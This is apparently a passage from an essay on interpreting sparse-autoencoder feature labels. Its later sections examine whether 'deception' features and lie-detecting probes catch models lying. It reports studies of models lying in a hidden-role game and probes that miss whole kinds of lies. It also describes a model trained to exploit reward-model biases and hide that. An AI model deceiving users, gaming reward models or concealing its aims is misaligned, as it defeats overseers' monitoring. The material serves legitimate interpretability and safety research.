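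SAEExplainer writes a label from a feature's direction alone, without using any example passages. But its label for the feature about film titles with "Hates" became credible only when invented titles of that kind activated the feature. Natural language autoencoders test a description by rebuilding the activation from it, which requires no new text, but a false description can pass that test. We can therefore learn little about what it takes to confirm a label from how it was produced, and neither determines what would make the label true.

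### The renaming argument

A language model computes with token numbers, and a separate list, the vocabulary, pairs each number with a piece of text. The argument that naming a feature always depends on tokens starts with a hypothetical case in which someone has all of a model's weights but not its vocabulary.

In the earlier example of vocabulary projection, a feature promoted the first of three tokens, "war", over "peace" and "the". If the vocabulary list read "jam", "mustard" and "of" instead, the weights and scores would be the same, but the feature would promote "jam". Three words can be assigned to three tokens in six ways, and the weights fit all six equally well. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible assignments is 50,000 factorial.

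The weights still show that this feature promotes token 1, suppresses token 2 and hardly affects token 3. But a label in English also requires knowing what text each token stands for, which the weights don't specify.

A similar problem arises in the philosophy of science. In 1927 Bertrand Russell held that science reveals only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things, and not what the things are like. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that such knowledge is almost empty because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Structural Realism* explains, any collection with enough things in it has any given structure.

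If we are told that some relation puts three objects in order, we learn only that there are three objects. In logic, a relation is just a set of pairs, so some relation orders any three objects. For example, the set (spoon, moon), (moon, shoe), (spoon, shoe) orders a spoon, the moon and a shoe. Russell accepted this criticism. According to *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* (Champagne, 2012), he told Newman in a letter that he felt rather embarrassed to have missed it.

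The renaming argument is weaker than Newman's objection. Newman lets the relation be any set of pairs, while a network's weights fix which units excite or inhibit which. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* separates the two cases. If we know only that some relations or other satisfy a theory, we know little more than how many objects there are. But if we know a particular structure up to a renaming of its objects, we know a lot about how they are related, though not which objects they are. We know the features of a model without a vocabulary in this second way.

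Newman's stronger problem arises again when researchers can freely choose how activations correspond to concepts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines claims that a network carries out a particular algorithm. To support such a claim, researchers look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They test the map by swapping in values from another input, much as Huang and colleagues did with neurons, and checking whether the network's answer changes as it would under the algorithm.

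Sutter and colleagues proved that any network can match any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof assumes, roughly, that different inputs produce different activations and that some activation can produce each output. They also tested such maps on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". The maps scored 100 percent on the swap test even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The problem does not arise if the map has to be linear.

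Sutter and colleagues did not allow any renaming of the inputs and outputs. Even with the tokens fixed at both ends, what happens in between can fit almost any description unless we assume something about how models store information. The usual assumption, which is built into SAEs, is that they store it linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives one reason for this assumption, which is that later parts of a system can easily read information stored linearly. The paper reports no known proven exception in a large pretrained language model, but small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences do store them non-linearly. On this argument, tokens are necessary for naming features but not sufficient.

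### Guessing the missing words

The renaming argument assumes that the person with the weights knows nothing else, but in practice that person also knows a language, which makes a big difference.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) compares a purely symbolic computer program to a person learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more symbols that the learner doesn't understand. Harnad calls this difficult for someone who already has a first language, and impossible for someone who has none. Cryptologists do decipher ancient scripts, but they already have a language and experience of the world. Someone trying to name features without a vocabulary would be in the same position as these cryptologists.

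There is some evidence that the deciphering can work. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used models that turn a whole text into one vector, called an embedding. Two such models give the same text unrelated vectors. The researchers embedded a million passages with one model and a million different passages with the other, then trained a translator without any matching pairs. The translator had to produce vectors that looked like the second model's, recover the original vectors when translating back, and keep the distances between texts the same.

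For each new text, the researchers checked whether the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one. The success rate was 82 to 100 percent on texts similar to the training data, depending on the models. On medical records, it fell to 1 percent for one pair of models and below 15 percent for several others. Translation between GTE and Stella was perfect even on medical records, but these two models already matched on ordinary text without any translation. The researchers also chose the best of several training runs, because training was unstable.

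The match is rougher when the two models have less in common. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) matched image models to language models without any captioned images. The method sorts each set of vectors into 30 clusters, pairs the clusters so that the pattern of similarities agrees as closely as possible, and then refines the match. On average, 15.4 percent of candidates were closer to an item than its true partner was. Guessing would give 50 percent, and a model trained on 400 million captioned images gives 0.06 percent. Adding a few known pairs greatly improved the match.

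These studies used embeddings of whole texts and images, not SAE features, so they show only that the approach is plausible. If it worked for features, someone could name a feature without access to the text that activates it or the tokens it promotes. But the names would come from a second model, whose vectors people can already interpret because they know which texts produced them. Naming the feature would therefore still depend on tokens, though not on the feature's own.

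*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) starts from the idea that a reader who already understands enough of the words in a dictionary can learn the rest from the definitions, and considers how small that starting vocabulary can be. We can similarly ask how few features must be named from input and output before the rest can be named from their relations to one another. Results from Schnaus and colleagues suggest that a small number may be enough to name many of the others.

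### What connections can settle

The opposite view is that a feature's connections can do work that examples cannot. They can rule out a label that every example supports.

Suppose a feature fires strongly on "bank" in financial news, and the explainer writes the label "the word bank". The weights show that the feature takes its value from two earlier features, a and b:

f = ReLU(2a − 3b)

Feature a fires on the word "bank", and feature b fires when the passage is about rivers. In financial news, a is 1 and b is 0, so f is 2. In a sentence about a river bank, both are 1, so the formula gives −1 and f is 0. The label "the word bank" is therefore wrong for f. We can tell this from the formula without finding a sentence about a river, and a search of financial news would never have revealed it.

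The order in which a model reads can also rule out a label. Most language models compute the activations on each token from only that token and the ones before it. If a model splits both "coffee" and "coffin" so that "coff" is its own token, the activations on "coff" are identical when the preceding text is the same. A feature that fires on "coff" therefore cannot distinguish the two words there, even if its examples suggest that it does.

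Both arguments still depend on tokens. In the "bank" example, we needed to know what a and b respond to. We could work that out from the features that feed into them, and so on back to the first layer, where the weights act directly on the vectors for single tokens. We can name those tokens using the vocabulary list. In practice, this tracing also gets unreliable, because a real feature may draw on thousands of others, with some interference from each.

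In the studies of curve detectors, researchers used an account of the weights to build a circuit by hand. But the evidence for that account was that the new neurons responded to curves as the originals did, which is a comparison of input-output behavior.

Still, connections have an advantage over examples, because the weights determine how a feature responds to every possible text, while examples cover only the texts someone tried. If a person can read from the weights that a feature never fires on passages about rivers, for example, that rule also holds for texts nobody has collected.

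### Many labels fit the same examples

Generalizing from the texts someone tried to all possible texts raises an old problem about evidence. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated it with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it was examined before a certain date and is green, or if it was not examined before that date and is blue. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims predict different colors for emeralds first examined on or after that date.

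More than one label can fit the same test results. If a feature fires on every snippet about food in a test corpus, the labels "food" and "food in this corpus and weather everywhere else" fit equally well, so no score on that corpus can distinguish them. Even if a researcher has tested a feature on all but 20 texts in a collection, there are still 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns of firing on the remaining texts.

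Not all of these rival labels are silly. In the Serbian study, a feature labeled "musical instruments" fired on a sentence in Latin script but not on the same sentence in Cyrillic. The label "musical instruments, except sometimes in Cyrillic" sounds as artificial as "grue", but it is more accurate.

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives a more ordinary case from Bricken and colleagues' small model. One feature that fires on "growing", in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* about growing grim about the mouth, has an automatic label about physical actions and states that involve force or effort. Growing grim hardly fits that label. Grindrod looked at the feature's strongest examples, which include "his knees flexed" and "eyes fluttered shut", and concluded that it fires on verbs that go with a part of the body. The automatic label fits some of these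 examples, and Grindrod's seems to fit all. Testing the feature on "she pushed the crate" would help decide between the two labels, since the sentence involves effort but names no body part.

Goodman answered his own puzzle by arguing that we rightly prefer words with a long record of successful predictions, such as "green", to words without one. Explainers do something similar when they choose familiar concepts. This preference works well for emeralds but is less safe for features, because nothing required a network to learn the distinctions that people find natural.

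A network's connections can help us rule out some labels without testing them. For example, a network can't respond to the date on which a researcher will read a passage, so we can dismiss labels that depend on that date. We would still have to test a label that mentions Cyrillic, because a network can respond to an alphabet.

### What would make a label true?

Even a complete record of when a feature fires doesn't settle what its label should be. Suppose a feature fires on both "coffee" and "coffin". It may represent coffee and fire on "coffin" by mistake, or it may represent "coffee or coffin" and make no mistake. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses this as the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised against theories that explain what a state represents by what causes it.

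The problem affects label scores too. A feature labeled "coffee" may have low precision because it also fires on "coffin", but someone can always raise the precision by changing the label to "coffee or coffin". Deciding whether the feature or the label is at fault requires an idea of what the feature is supposed to represent.

A feature may also represent nothing. Grindrod imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Some columns would recur, and combining them would rebuild many different words, but the columns would not be units of meaning. So an SAE's ability to rebuild activations from its features doesn't show that the features have meanings. Grindrod grants that many features make sense to people, which is some evidence that they differ from strips of paper.

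**Causes.** In the simplest form of the approach that philosophers associate with Fred Dretske, a state represents whatever it reliably indicates, as smoke indicates fire. This view favors input-side labels and explains why researchers start from the texts on which a feature fires. But it has trouble with error, because a feature that represents whatever makes it fire can't fire wrongly. One reply appeals to the feature's function. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes Karen Neander's version, which holds that perceptual states have the function of being reliably produced by certain aspects of the environment. A state can then fail at its function, but this version still favors an input-side label.

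Ruth Millikan explains what a state represents by how later parts of the system use it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes two requirements. The mechanism that produces the state must have the right history of selection, and the rest of the system must use the state in the right way. The emphasis on use points towards output-side labels, although the match isn't exact. Paulo and colleagues found a feature for reputation that has diffuse inputs and that the model uses to predict words about reputation. On Millikan's approach, the feature would represent the condition that must hold for this use to succeed, which is that a word about reputation is likely to come next.

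Grindrod's example from *Moby-Dick* also includes a feature with labels of both kinds. The human label, "Words predicting me/myself/I ?", describes what comes next, while the automatic label describes what makes the feature fire: first-person pronouns, actions and adverbs of time. The automatic label is the better attempt if what the feature represents depends on its causes, and the human label is better if it depends on how the feature is used.

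Knowing a feature's function doesn't remove all the uncertainty. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts Fodor's objection that several descriptions can fit the same function. A standard example is the frog that snaps at flies. Its visual system helps it eat, but we can describe its target as flies, food, or small dark moving things, because these coincide in the frog's natural surroundings. The same problem arises for a feature when two concepts always occur together in the training text.

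A further difficulty is that a feature's function may depend on how the model was trained. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* compares the pressure to reduce a model's loss to natural selection, so that the resulting weights have functions. But that pressure rewards predicting words. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) considers the worry that a model trained only in this way has functions concerning words and none concerning the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can escape this limit, for example when further training rewards them for true statements. For labels, this makes "text about Paris" safer than "Paris", because it doesn't claim that the feature concerns the city itself.

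Nicholas Shea's 2018 account draws on both the input and output approaches. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), it emphasizes two relations between a state and the world: a correlation with a causal basis, and a structural correspondence like the one between a map and a city. The relation must also help explain how the system succeeds at what it does. On this account, the best label would combine input-side and output-side evidence, as the labels from Gur-Arieh and colleagues and from DAFI do.

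Shea's view also handles cases without a history. Swampman is an imaginary creature from philosophy that comes into being by chance and is physically identical to a person. If a state needs a history of selection to represent anything, none of Swampman's thoughts are about anything. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports Shea's answer that Swampman's states have no settled content at first but can gain it as the creature interacts with its surroundings and learns from success and failure.

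In a language model with random weights, Heap and colleagues found a feature that fires on the word "vegetables". The feature represents the word if having a reliable cause is enough for representation, but it represents nothing if representation needs training or use. Either way, the label accurately describes when the feature fires.

Stricter accounts of representation also consider how the whole model behaves. *Representation in large language models* sets four conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must be able to use the information, using it must enable reliable behavior concerning the thing, and the state must play a part in the mechanism behind that behavior. By this standard, the claim that a feature represents refunds depends partly on how the model deals with refunds, unlike the weaker claim that the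 feature fires on text about refunds.

### Labels as handles

Some uses of features seem not to need a true label. On this view, a feature matters if it helps to detect or change something. Its label lets people find it again and talk about it, but need not describe anything. The feature's number would work better for this, since several features can share a label.

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built a detector that predicts, before an AI agent acts, whether its next step requires a tool, such as a search or a calculation. They ran GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B on records of agents at work, passed the models' activations through SAEs, and ranked the features by how well each separated steps that needed a tool from steps that did not. A simple classifier then made the prediction from the highest-ranked features. A language model labeled a few of the features afterwards,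 from their top-activating examples, so the detector does not depend on the labels.

But the researchers had already named the target. They used the agents' recorded actions to label the training steps "tool needed" or "no tool needed", and the classifier learned from those steps, so the features themselves did not need names. An unnamed feature can show that something recurs, but someone has to say what it is before anyone can use the feature to detect it.

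In the same study, a classifier that read the raw activations, without an SAE, predicted better. Tatsat and Shater kept the SAE because people can inspect its features and trace a warning back to them when something goes wrong. That benefit depends on the labels describing the features accurately, and if they don't, the simpler classifier is the better choice.

A detector without a description is also hard to trust on new material. For example, one that responds to "coff" may detect coffee well in restaurant reviews but fail on a funeral home's records, which mention coffins. A correct description, unlike a handle, would let us predict that failure.

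A feature can work well as a detector without affecting what the model does. Tatsat and Shater set the top features to zero and measured how the classifier's prediction changed. They note that this tests what the classifier relies on. Testing whether the features affect the agent's own choice to use a tool would require changing them while the model generates its response, which they leave to future work.

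## How do wrong labels mislead claims about deception and goals?

A feature labeled "deception" might fire when a model reads a news report about a fraud trial, writes a scene in which a character lies, or gives a user an answer that conflicts with information it has. The label is the same in all three cases, but only the last would be evidence that the model deceives people.

Explainers rarely have examples of the model lying, because top-activating examples usually come from web pages and other existing text, which the model processes without answering anyone. Templeton and colleagues describe a "sycophantic praise" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest examples are lines of dialogue, including a toast to the Emperor Nero. Their feature for self-improving AI responds to people speculating about machines that can improve themselves. Both descriptions fit the text, but a reader could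 easily take them for descriptions of Claude.

Lies also tend to look like ordinary statements. In a game with secret teams, "I am a Liberal" can be true from one player and a lie from another. To detect the lie, a feature would have to respond to the mismatch between the statement and the player's real team, which the text may have mentioned thousands of tokens earlier. An explainer given 32-token snippets could not distinguish such a feature from one about political parties.

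Different label errors lead to different mistakes about a model's aims:

| Problem with the label "deception" | Mistaken conclusion |
|---|---|
| The feature also fires on unrelated text, such as courtroom vocabulary (low precision) | The model is deceiving someone, when it is only summarizing a trial |
| The feature doesn't fire on some lies (low recall) | The model is honest, because the feature is silent |
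| The label describes the feature's inputs but not its effects | Turning the feature down will stop the model from lying |
| The feature responds to deception as a topic | The model intends to deceive, when the subject has merely come up |

Templeton and colleagues addressed the last of these mistakes when they warned against reading too much into such features. In their view, finding the features was no reason to think models more dangerous, because researchers already knew that models can behave badly without adequate safety training. They thought researchers should study when these features fire and what circuits they belong to. They also said their work did not show that any feature was useful for safety, only that many plausibly were.

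The steering experiments by Templeton and colleagues need similar caution. When they set the sycophantic praise feature to five times its highest observed value, Claude lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Without steering, it politely pointed out that the saying was old. When they set a feature related to hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, Claude alternated between racist text and condemning itself for it. They note that this doesn't mean the model would produce racist text in normal use.

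Even strong activity in normal use is a poor guide to which features a model relies on. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then removed features one at a time to see which mattered for the answer, "Sacramento". Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, had one of the five largest effects but ranked 70th by activity. The researchers call this example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows why a highly active "deception" feature need not have shaped the answer.

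### The Secret Agenda

A more direct test is to get a model to lie and check whether its deception features fire. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) did this with a game adapted from the board game Secret Hitler. The players are three Liberals, one Fascist and one Fascist Leader, and the Fascists win if the group elects their leader president within ten rounds.

Each model received an invented transcript of the game's first five rounds and most of the sixth, in which it was the Fascist Leader and a candidate for president. Two other players demanded that it name its party. The rules prohibited lying in speeches, but nobody enforced them. The model then had to write its speech. DeLeeuw and colleagues counted a claim to be a Liberal as a lie, whatever the model might believe.

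All 38 models tested lied at least once. The leading models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, lied in every run, while Grok 3 lied in two of ten. When the researchers renamed the teams Snails and Slugs, all six models they tried also lied at least once. In a version with teams called Truthers and Liars, Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted that it was a Liar.

Lying "at least once" is a weak standard because the number of runs per model ranged from 2 to 30. A model that lies 20 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of lying at least once in ten runs, but only a 36 percent chance in two. DeLeeuw and colleagues had no budget for computing, lost some records when a hosting service closed, and describe their findings as preliminary. They also acknowledge that the results don't show that models would start lying unprompted, because the prompt opens with an instruction to play ruthlessly to win.

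The first test of labels used Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for its Gemma 2 models. The researchers searched its labels for words such as "deception" and "dishonesty". Features with labels about deception and betrayal, deception and manipulation, falsehoods in political speech, and misinformation in the news did not activate during most of the lies. Only a feature about secrecy activated reliably.

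The same features were mostly inactive on examples from an earlier study, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid from its manager that it had used inside information. But Gemma was reading another model's lies, so this part of the test can't show whether the features respond to Gemma's own lies.

The game's prompt makes the features' inactivity harder to interpret. It describes the game as one of "trust, deception, and dangerous elections" and includes a law about deception in speeches. One might expect a feature for deception as a topic to fire on those words. DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report activity on the prompt separately from activity on the model's speech, so the labels may have been wrong even about the topic, or the features may have fired only on text the researchers did not examine.

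In the second test, the researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. They chose more than 100 features by hand, mostly for labels related to deception, lying, scheming and identity, and adjusted them between −1 (strongest suppression) and +1 (strongest amplification). The model played the leader of the Slugs and kept claiming to be a Snail. It lied whether the feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 or +1. Suppressing a feature about bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool could control at least some topics.

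An appendix lists three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features at once as far as possible occasionally stopped the lying, but the text became much less coherent.
- Amplifying a feature labeled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies.
- Amplifying a feature about people falling for tricks made the model lie in response to prompts where it otherwise didn't.

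The exceptions qualify the main result and show that the labels were a poor guide to which features would help. The feature that produced confessions had a label about grammar, so someone looking for an honesty feature would be unlikely to try it.

These were manual tests with few runs, and failing to stop the lies doesn't prove that the features play no part in them. Several features might support the same lie, so suppressing one might not be enough. DeLeeuw and colleagues also suggest that a feature essential to lying might be essential to playing the game too. In that case, the runs that ended in gibberish might include successful interventions that the researchers could not recognize.

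### Did unlabeled features do better?

In a separate experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave 149 prompts about insider trading to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They sorted its responses into those that carried out the illegal trade, those that found a trade without carrying it out, and all others, which they counted as refusals. Most were refusals. They then used t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a two-dimensional map, to analyze the SAE activations without relying on labels. Trades and refusals appeared in separate areas of the map. The result was similar with a smaller SAE made for Llama 8B.

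DeLeeuw and colleagues describe this as separating deceptive from compliant responses, but they defined the groups by whether the model placed an order, not by whether it was honest. A model can carry out an illegal trade and openly report it, or refuse a trade and give a false reason. In the smaller SAE, which did have labels, the features that differed most between the groups had labels about quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These labels suggest that the features distinguish placing an order from not placing one.

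They also used the same responses to choose the most distinctive features and to display them. With about 65,000 features and 149 prompts, some features would differ between two groups by chance, so a chart of the largest differences would show a clear pattern even if the groups did not really differ. Testing the chosen features on new prompts would show how much of the pattern is real.

The two experiments also differ in how the researchers chose features. In the game, they searched for features by label and checked whether those features fired. In the trading task, they already knew how the model had responded and looked for any features that differed between the groups of responses. The second approach can use every feature in the SAE, but the differences it finds may have nothing to do with deception.

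### Why might the deception features have stayed silent?

One explanation is that the labels were wrong or too broad. A feature labeled "falsehoods in political speech" might fire on journalists' reports about false claims and not on the claims themselves. DeLeeuw and colleagues suspect the labeling process, partly because steering sometimes changed the form of a lie without removing it.

Another explanation is that the SAE has no feature for this kind of lie. The Gemma SAE had about 16,000 features, and a concept it missed or split up would have no label to search for. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique of the work by Templeton and colleagues, raises this as its main concern. SAEs clearly find some interpretable features, but it is unclear whether they can find one that a researcher has chosen in advance. According to the critique, the published results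 are ample evidence of failure. If the SAE had no feature for this kind of lie, better labels would not have helped DeLeeuw and colleagues, who would have needed a different SAE or another method.

A third possibility is that the model didn't need to represent deception. The prompt assigns it a role and tells it to win, and claiming to be a Snail is a normal move in such a game, like bluffing in poker. The model could produce that claim by predicting what a player in this position would say. The other players existed only in the transcript, so no real person was misled. On this reading, the features did not activate because the model was writing a character's lines.

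The models' written reasoning is some evidence against this third explanation. Before its speech, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the system couldn't verify its party and that "you can lie", so it evidently had the concept of lying available. But the researchers examined features in Gemma and Llama, and Gemini's reasoning can't show what those models represented. Even if a model explicitly planned to lie, the goal would still have come from the prompt. The experiment can support the claim that these models lie when a game rewards it, but not that they had their own aim to deceive.

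The three explanations predict different results. If the labels are wrong, some feature not labeled as deception should still distinguish a false "I am a Snail" from a true one. If the SAE lacks the feature, a classifier trained on the raw activations should be able to distinguish them, but no SAE feature should. If the lie is just a line the model wrote for a character, perhaps both the features and the classifier will show only which team the prompt assigned.

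### Do all lies look alike inside a model?

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied deceptive instructions without starting from labels. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to answer "True" or "False" to factual statements. The prompt told the model to be honest, to be dishonest and answer incorrectly, or simply to answer. On simple affirmative statements, Llama's accuracy fell from 97 percent under the honest instruction to 10 percent under the dishonest one.

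The researchers averaged each SAE feature's activation under each instruction and looked for the largest differences. A few features were active under one instruction and almost inactive under another. In Llama, one feature in layer 16 was active almost only under the honest instruction, and one in layer 32 almost only under the dishonest one. The honest and neutral instructions produced similar activations.

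This method avoids the mistakes of an explainer, but the dishonest prompt contains the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly". A feature that responds to those instructions would show the same switch as one that responds to giving a false answer. Long and colleagues did not change the features to see whether the answers changed, and they studied only lies the model was instructed to tell. Their term "deception-associated features" is accurate if it isn't taken to mean that the features cause deception.

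Researchers can also train a probe directly on examples of lies. They often use DolusChat, a collection of about 65,000 conversations that Cundy and Gleave (2025) introduced in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. In one example, a finance chief asks an AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened with an app's recommendations. The assistant has been told that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The example includes two answers, one that admits this and one that denies anything happened.

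GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the conversations, so a probe for another model learns from activations on lies that the model is reading, not lies it chose to tell. The probe may still work on the model's own lies, but it has to generalize to them, much as a label based on web text does.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 DolusChat examples and tested them on four kinds of lies from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by open models. The results below are for a simple linear probe about two-thirds of the way through Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters. The second column gives the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5. The third gives the share of lies the probe caught at its default threshold.

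| Kind of lie | Lie scores higher | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human, because the prompt asks for it | 0.84 | 99% |
| Denying knowledge of a user's gender after training to keep it secret | 0.56 | 10% |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.31 | 76% |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0% |

On the last kind of lie, the probe did far worse than chance because it usually gave honest answers higher scores than lies. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a direct fabrication in roughly the opposite way to a false denial of dangerous knowledge. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned something that often accompanies lies in DolusChat but accompanies honesty here. Moustafa and colleagues list the differences between the training and test conversations among the likely causes.

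The activations did contain usable information about these lies. A new probe, trained on half of a test set of false denials of dangerous knowledge, scored 0.95 on the other half. This probe had an advantage because it read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the answer had been deceptive. But the result suggests that the original probe failed because it detected the wrong pattern.

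The type of lie in the training data mattered too. Moustafa and colleagues trained separate probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. For the two sets of lies about dangerous subjects, probes trained on omissions worked best at the deeper layer. For lies about identity, probes trained on fabrications worked best. Training on a mixture of all three was never best. The study covered two layers and did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, so the ranking of the lie types is less certain than the large failures in the table.

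In Gemma 2 27B, probes on SAE features scored about the same as probes on raw activations, or slightly lower. Cundy and Gleave also found that their SAE-based detector was generally weaker than one using raw activations.

These studies don't test automated labels, but they are relevant to how much a label can show. A probe trained on thousands of tokens from clear examples of lying can still fail on a different kind of lie. There is even less reason to expect a single feature to detect lying in general when an explainer inferred its "deception" label from a few snippets of web text. An auditor who takes the feature's inactivity as evidence that a model isn't lying would need to know which kinds of lies activate it.

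### Deception features and claims of consciousness

Labels can also mislead researchers who use them to judge whether a model's statements about itself are sincere. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told models to focus continuously on their own act of focusing. Most of the models then described having some experience, though they usually denied this under other prompts.

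To find out whether models' claims to be conscious were role-play, Berg and colleagues steered features of Llama 3.3 70B with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". In each trial they picked two to four of these features at random, suppressed or amplified them together, and asked the model whether it was conscious. The model answered yes in 96 percent of 50 trials with the features suppressed and 16 percent of 50 trials with them amplified.

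Berg and colleagues reason that if the claims were role-play, amplifying the role-play features should have produced more of them. It produced fewer, so they suggest that the models may be role-playing when they deny having experiences. They don't claim that the models are conscious. As further support, they steered the same features while the model answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified.

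This reasoning works only if the labels describe what the features do to the model's output. Amplifying a feature that fires on descriptions of role-play may just make the model talk about pretending, rather than role-play more. Some of the answers under amplification fit this reading. The model described its words as "a fabrication of awareness" and itself as a machine that maintains an illusion. A model steered towards the subject of pretense may well say that its consciousness is a pretense when asked about it.

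Another objection is that companies train models to deny being conscious, and steering may have weakened that habit. Berg and colleagues tested whether steering the features weakens trained habits in general, using prompts about violence, sex, politics and self-harm, topics that models also learn to avoid. They saw little change, and they found no claims of experience when they steered the features after the control prompts. These results make a general loss of training less likely, but they don't rule out an effect on the habit of denying consciousness, and Berg and colleagues agree that partial interference remains possible.

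A model might imitate human descriptions of experience from its training data without representing the imitation as role-play. A role-play feature would then be inactive even though the model's claims about its experience were not sincere.

The TruthfulQA result is also ambiguous. Comparing suppression with amplification doesn't show whether one made the model more truthful or the other made it less so. Strong steering in any direction can damage a model's answers. Lee and colleagues found that random directions lowered the probability of correct details, but Berg and colleagues' main results don't include a comparison with random features. And a wrong answer on TruthfulQA can be an honest mistake, so the score doesn't measure lying.

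*The Secret Agenda* and Berg and colleagues both used Goodfire's tools to steer a feature of Llama 3.3 70B labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods." It is probably the same feature, although several features can share a label. In the game used in *The Secret Agenda*, the model lied at both the feature's lowest and highest settings. If suppressing the feature made the model more honest in general, it should have lied less often at the lowest setting. Berg and colleagues used weaker steering and mostly adjusted several features together, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that this feature controls honesty.

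### Why most alarms can be false

Even a feature that really does respond to a model's lies could be a poor basis for accusing it, because lies may be rare. Suppose a company checks 100,000 transcripts of conversations with its model, and the model deceives the user in 1 of every 1,000. A feature labeled "deception" fires in 60 percent of the deceptive transcripts and 2 percent of the others. These numbers are invented, but they give the following result:

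| | Feature fires | Feature is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not deceptive | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,058 | 97,942 | 100,000 |

Only 60 of the 2,058 alarms are true, so treating "the deception feature fired" as an accusation would be wrong about 97 percent of the time. The feature could still help the company decide which transcripts people should read first, because a transcript that triggers it is 29 times as likely to be deceptive as one chosen at random.

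A typical test would not reveal this. If half of the test transcripts were deceptive, 60 of every 62 alarms from the same feature would be true, or 97 percent. Detection scores have the same limitation because they usually come from equal numbers of snippets where the feature fires and where it doesn't.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more lies. If the feature fired in all 100 deceptive transcripts, only about 5 percent of its alarms would be true. At the original 60 percent detection rate, half of its alarms would be true if it fired in only about 0.06 percent of the honest transcripts. Cundy and Gleave describe earlier probes that caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers and falsely flagged 1 percent of honest ones. If 1 transcript in 1,000 were deceptive, only about 9 percent of those probes' alarms would be true.

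False alarms are also unlikely to be spread evenly across users. A feature that responds to deception as a topic will fire repeatedly for a crime novelist, a fraud investigator or a teacher preparing a lesson on propaganda. Requiring several alarms before investigating a conversation would not remove these cases, because the topic triggers every alarm.

A feature's silence can also be misleading. In the example, 99.96 percent of the transcripts where the feature is silent are free of deception, but so are 99.9 percent of all the transcripts, so a company could make nearly the same claim without checking any features. The silent group still includes 40 of the 100 deceptive transcripts. If the feature misses one kind of lie altogether, as the probes did, all 40 could be of that kind.

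## What checks does a claim about goals need when it rests on labels?

When researchers find a "deception" feature in an ordinary model, they can't check it against a known answer about whether the model deceives anyone. They can create a case with a known answer by training a goal into a model and having other people search for it.

### An aim that researchers planted

Developers often train an assistant with a second network, called a reward model, which scores the assistant's answers in place of a person. Reward models have biases, so an assistant can earn high scores by exploiting them. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit such biases and to hide that it was doing so.

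According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model first read invented documents about a paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases of reward models. These included favoring recipes with chocolate and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

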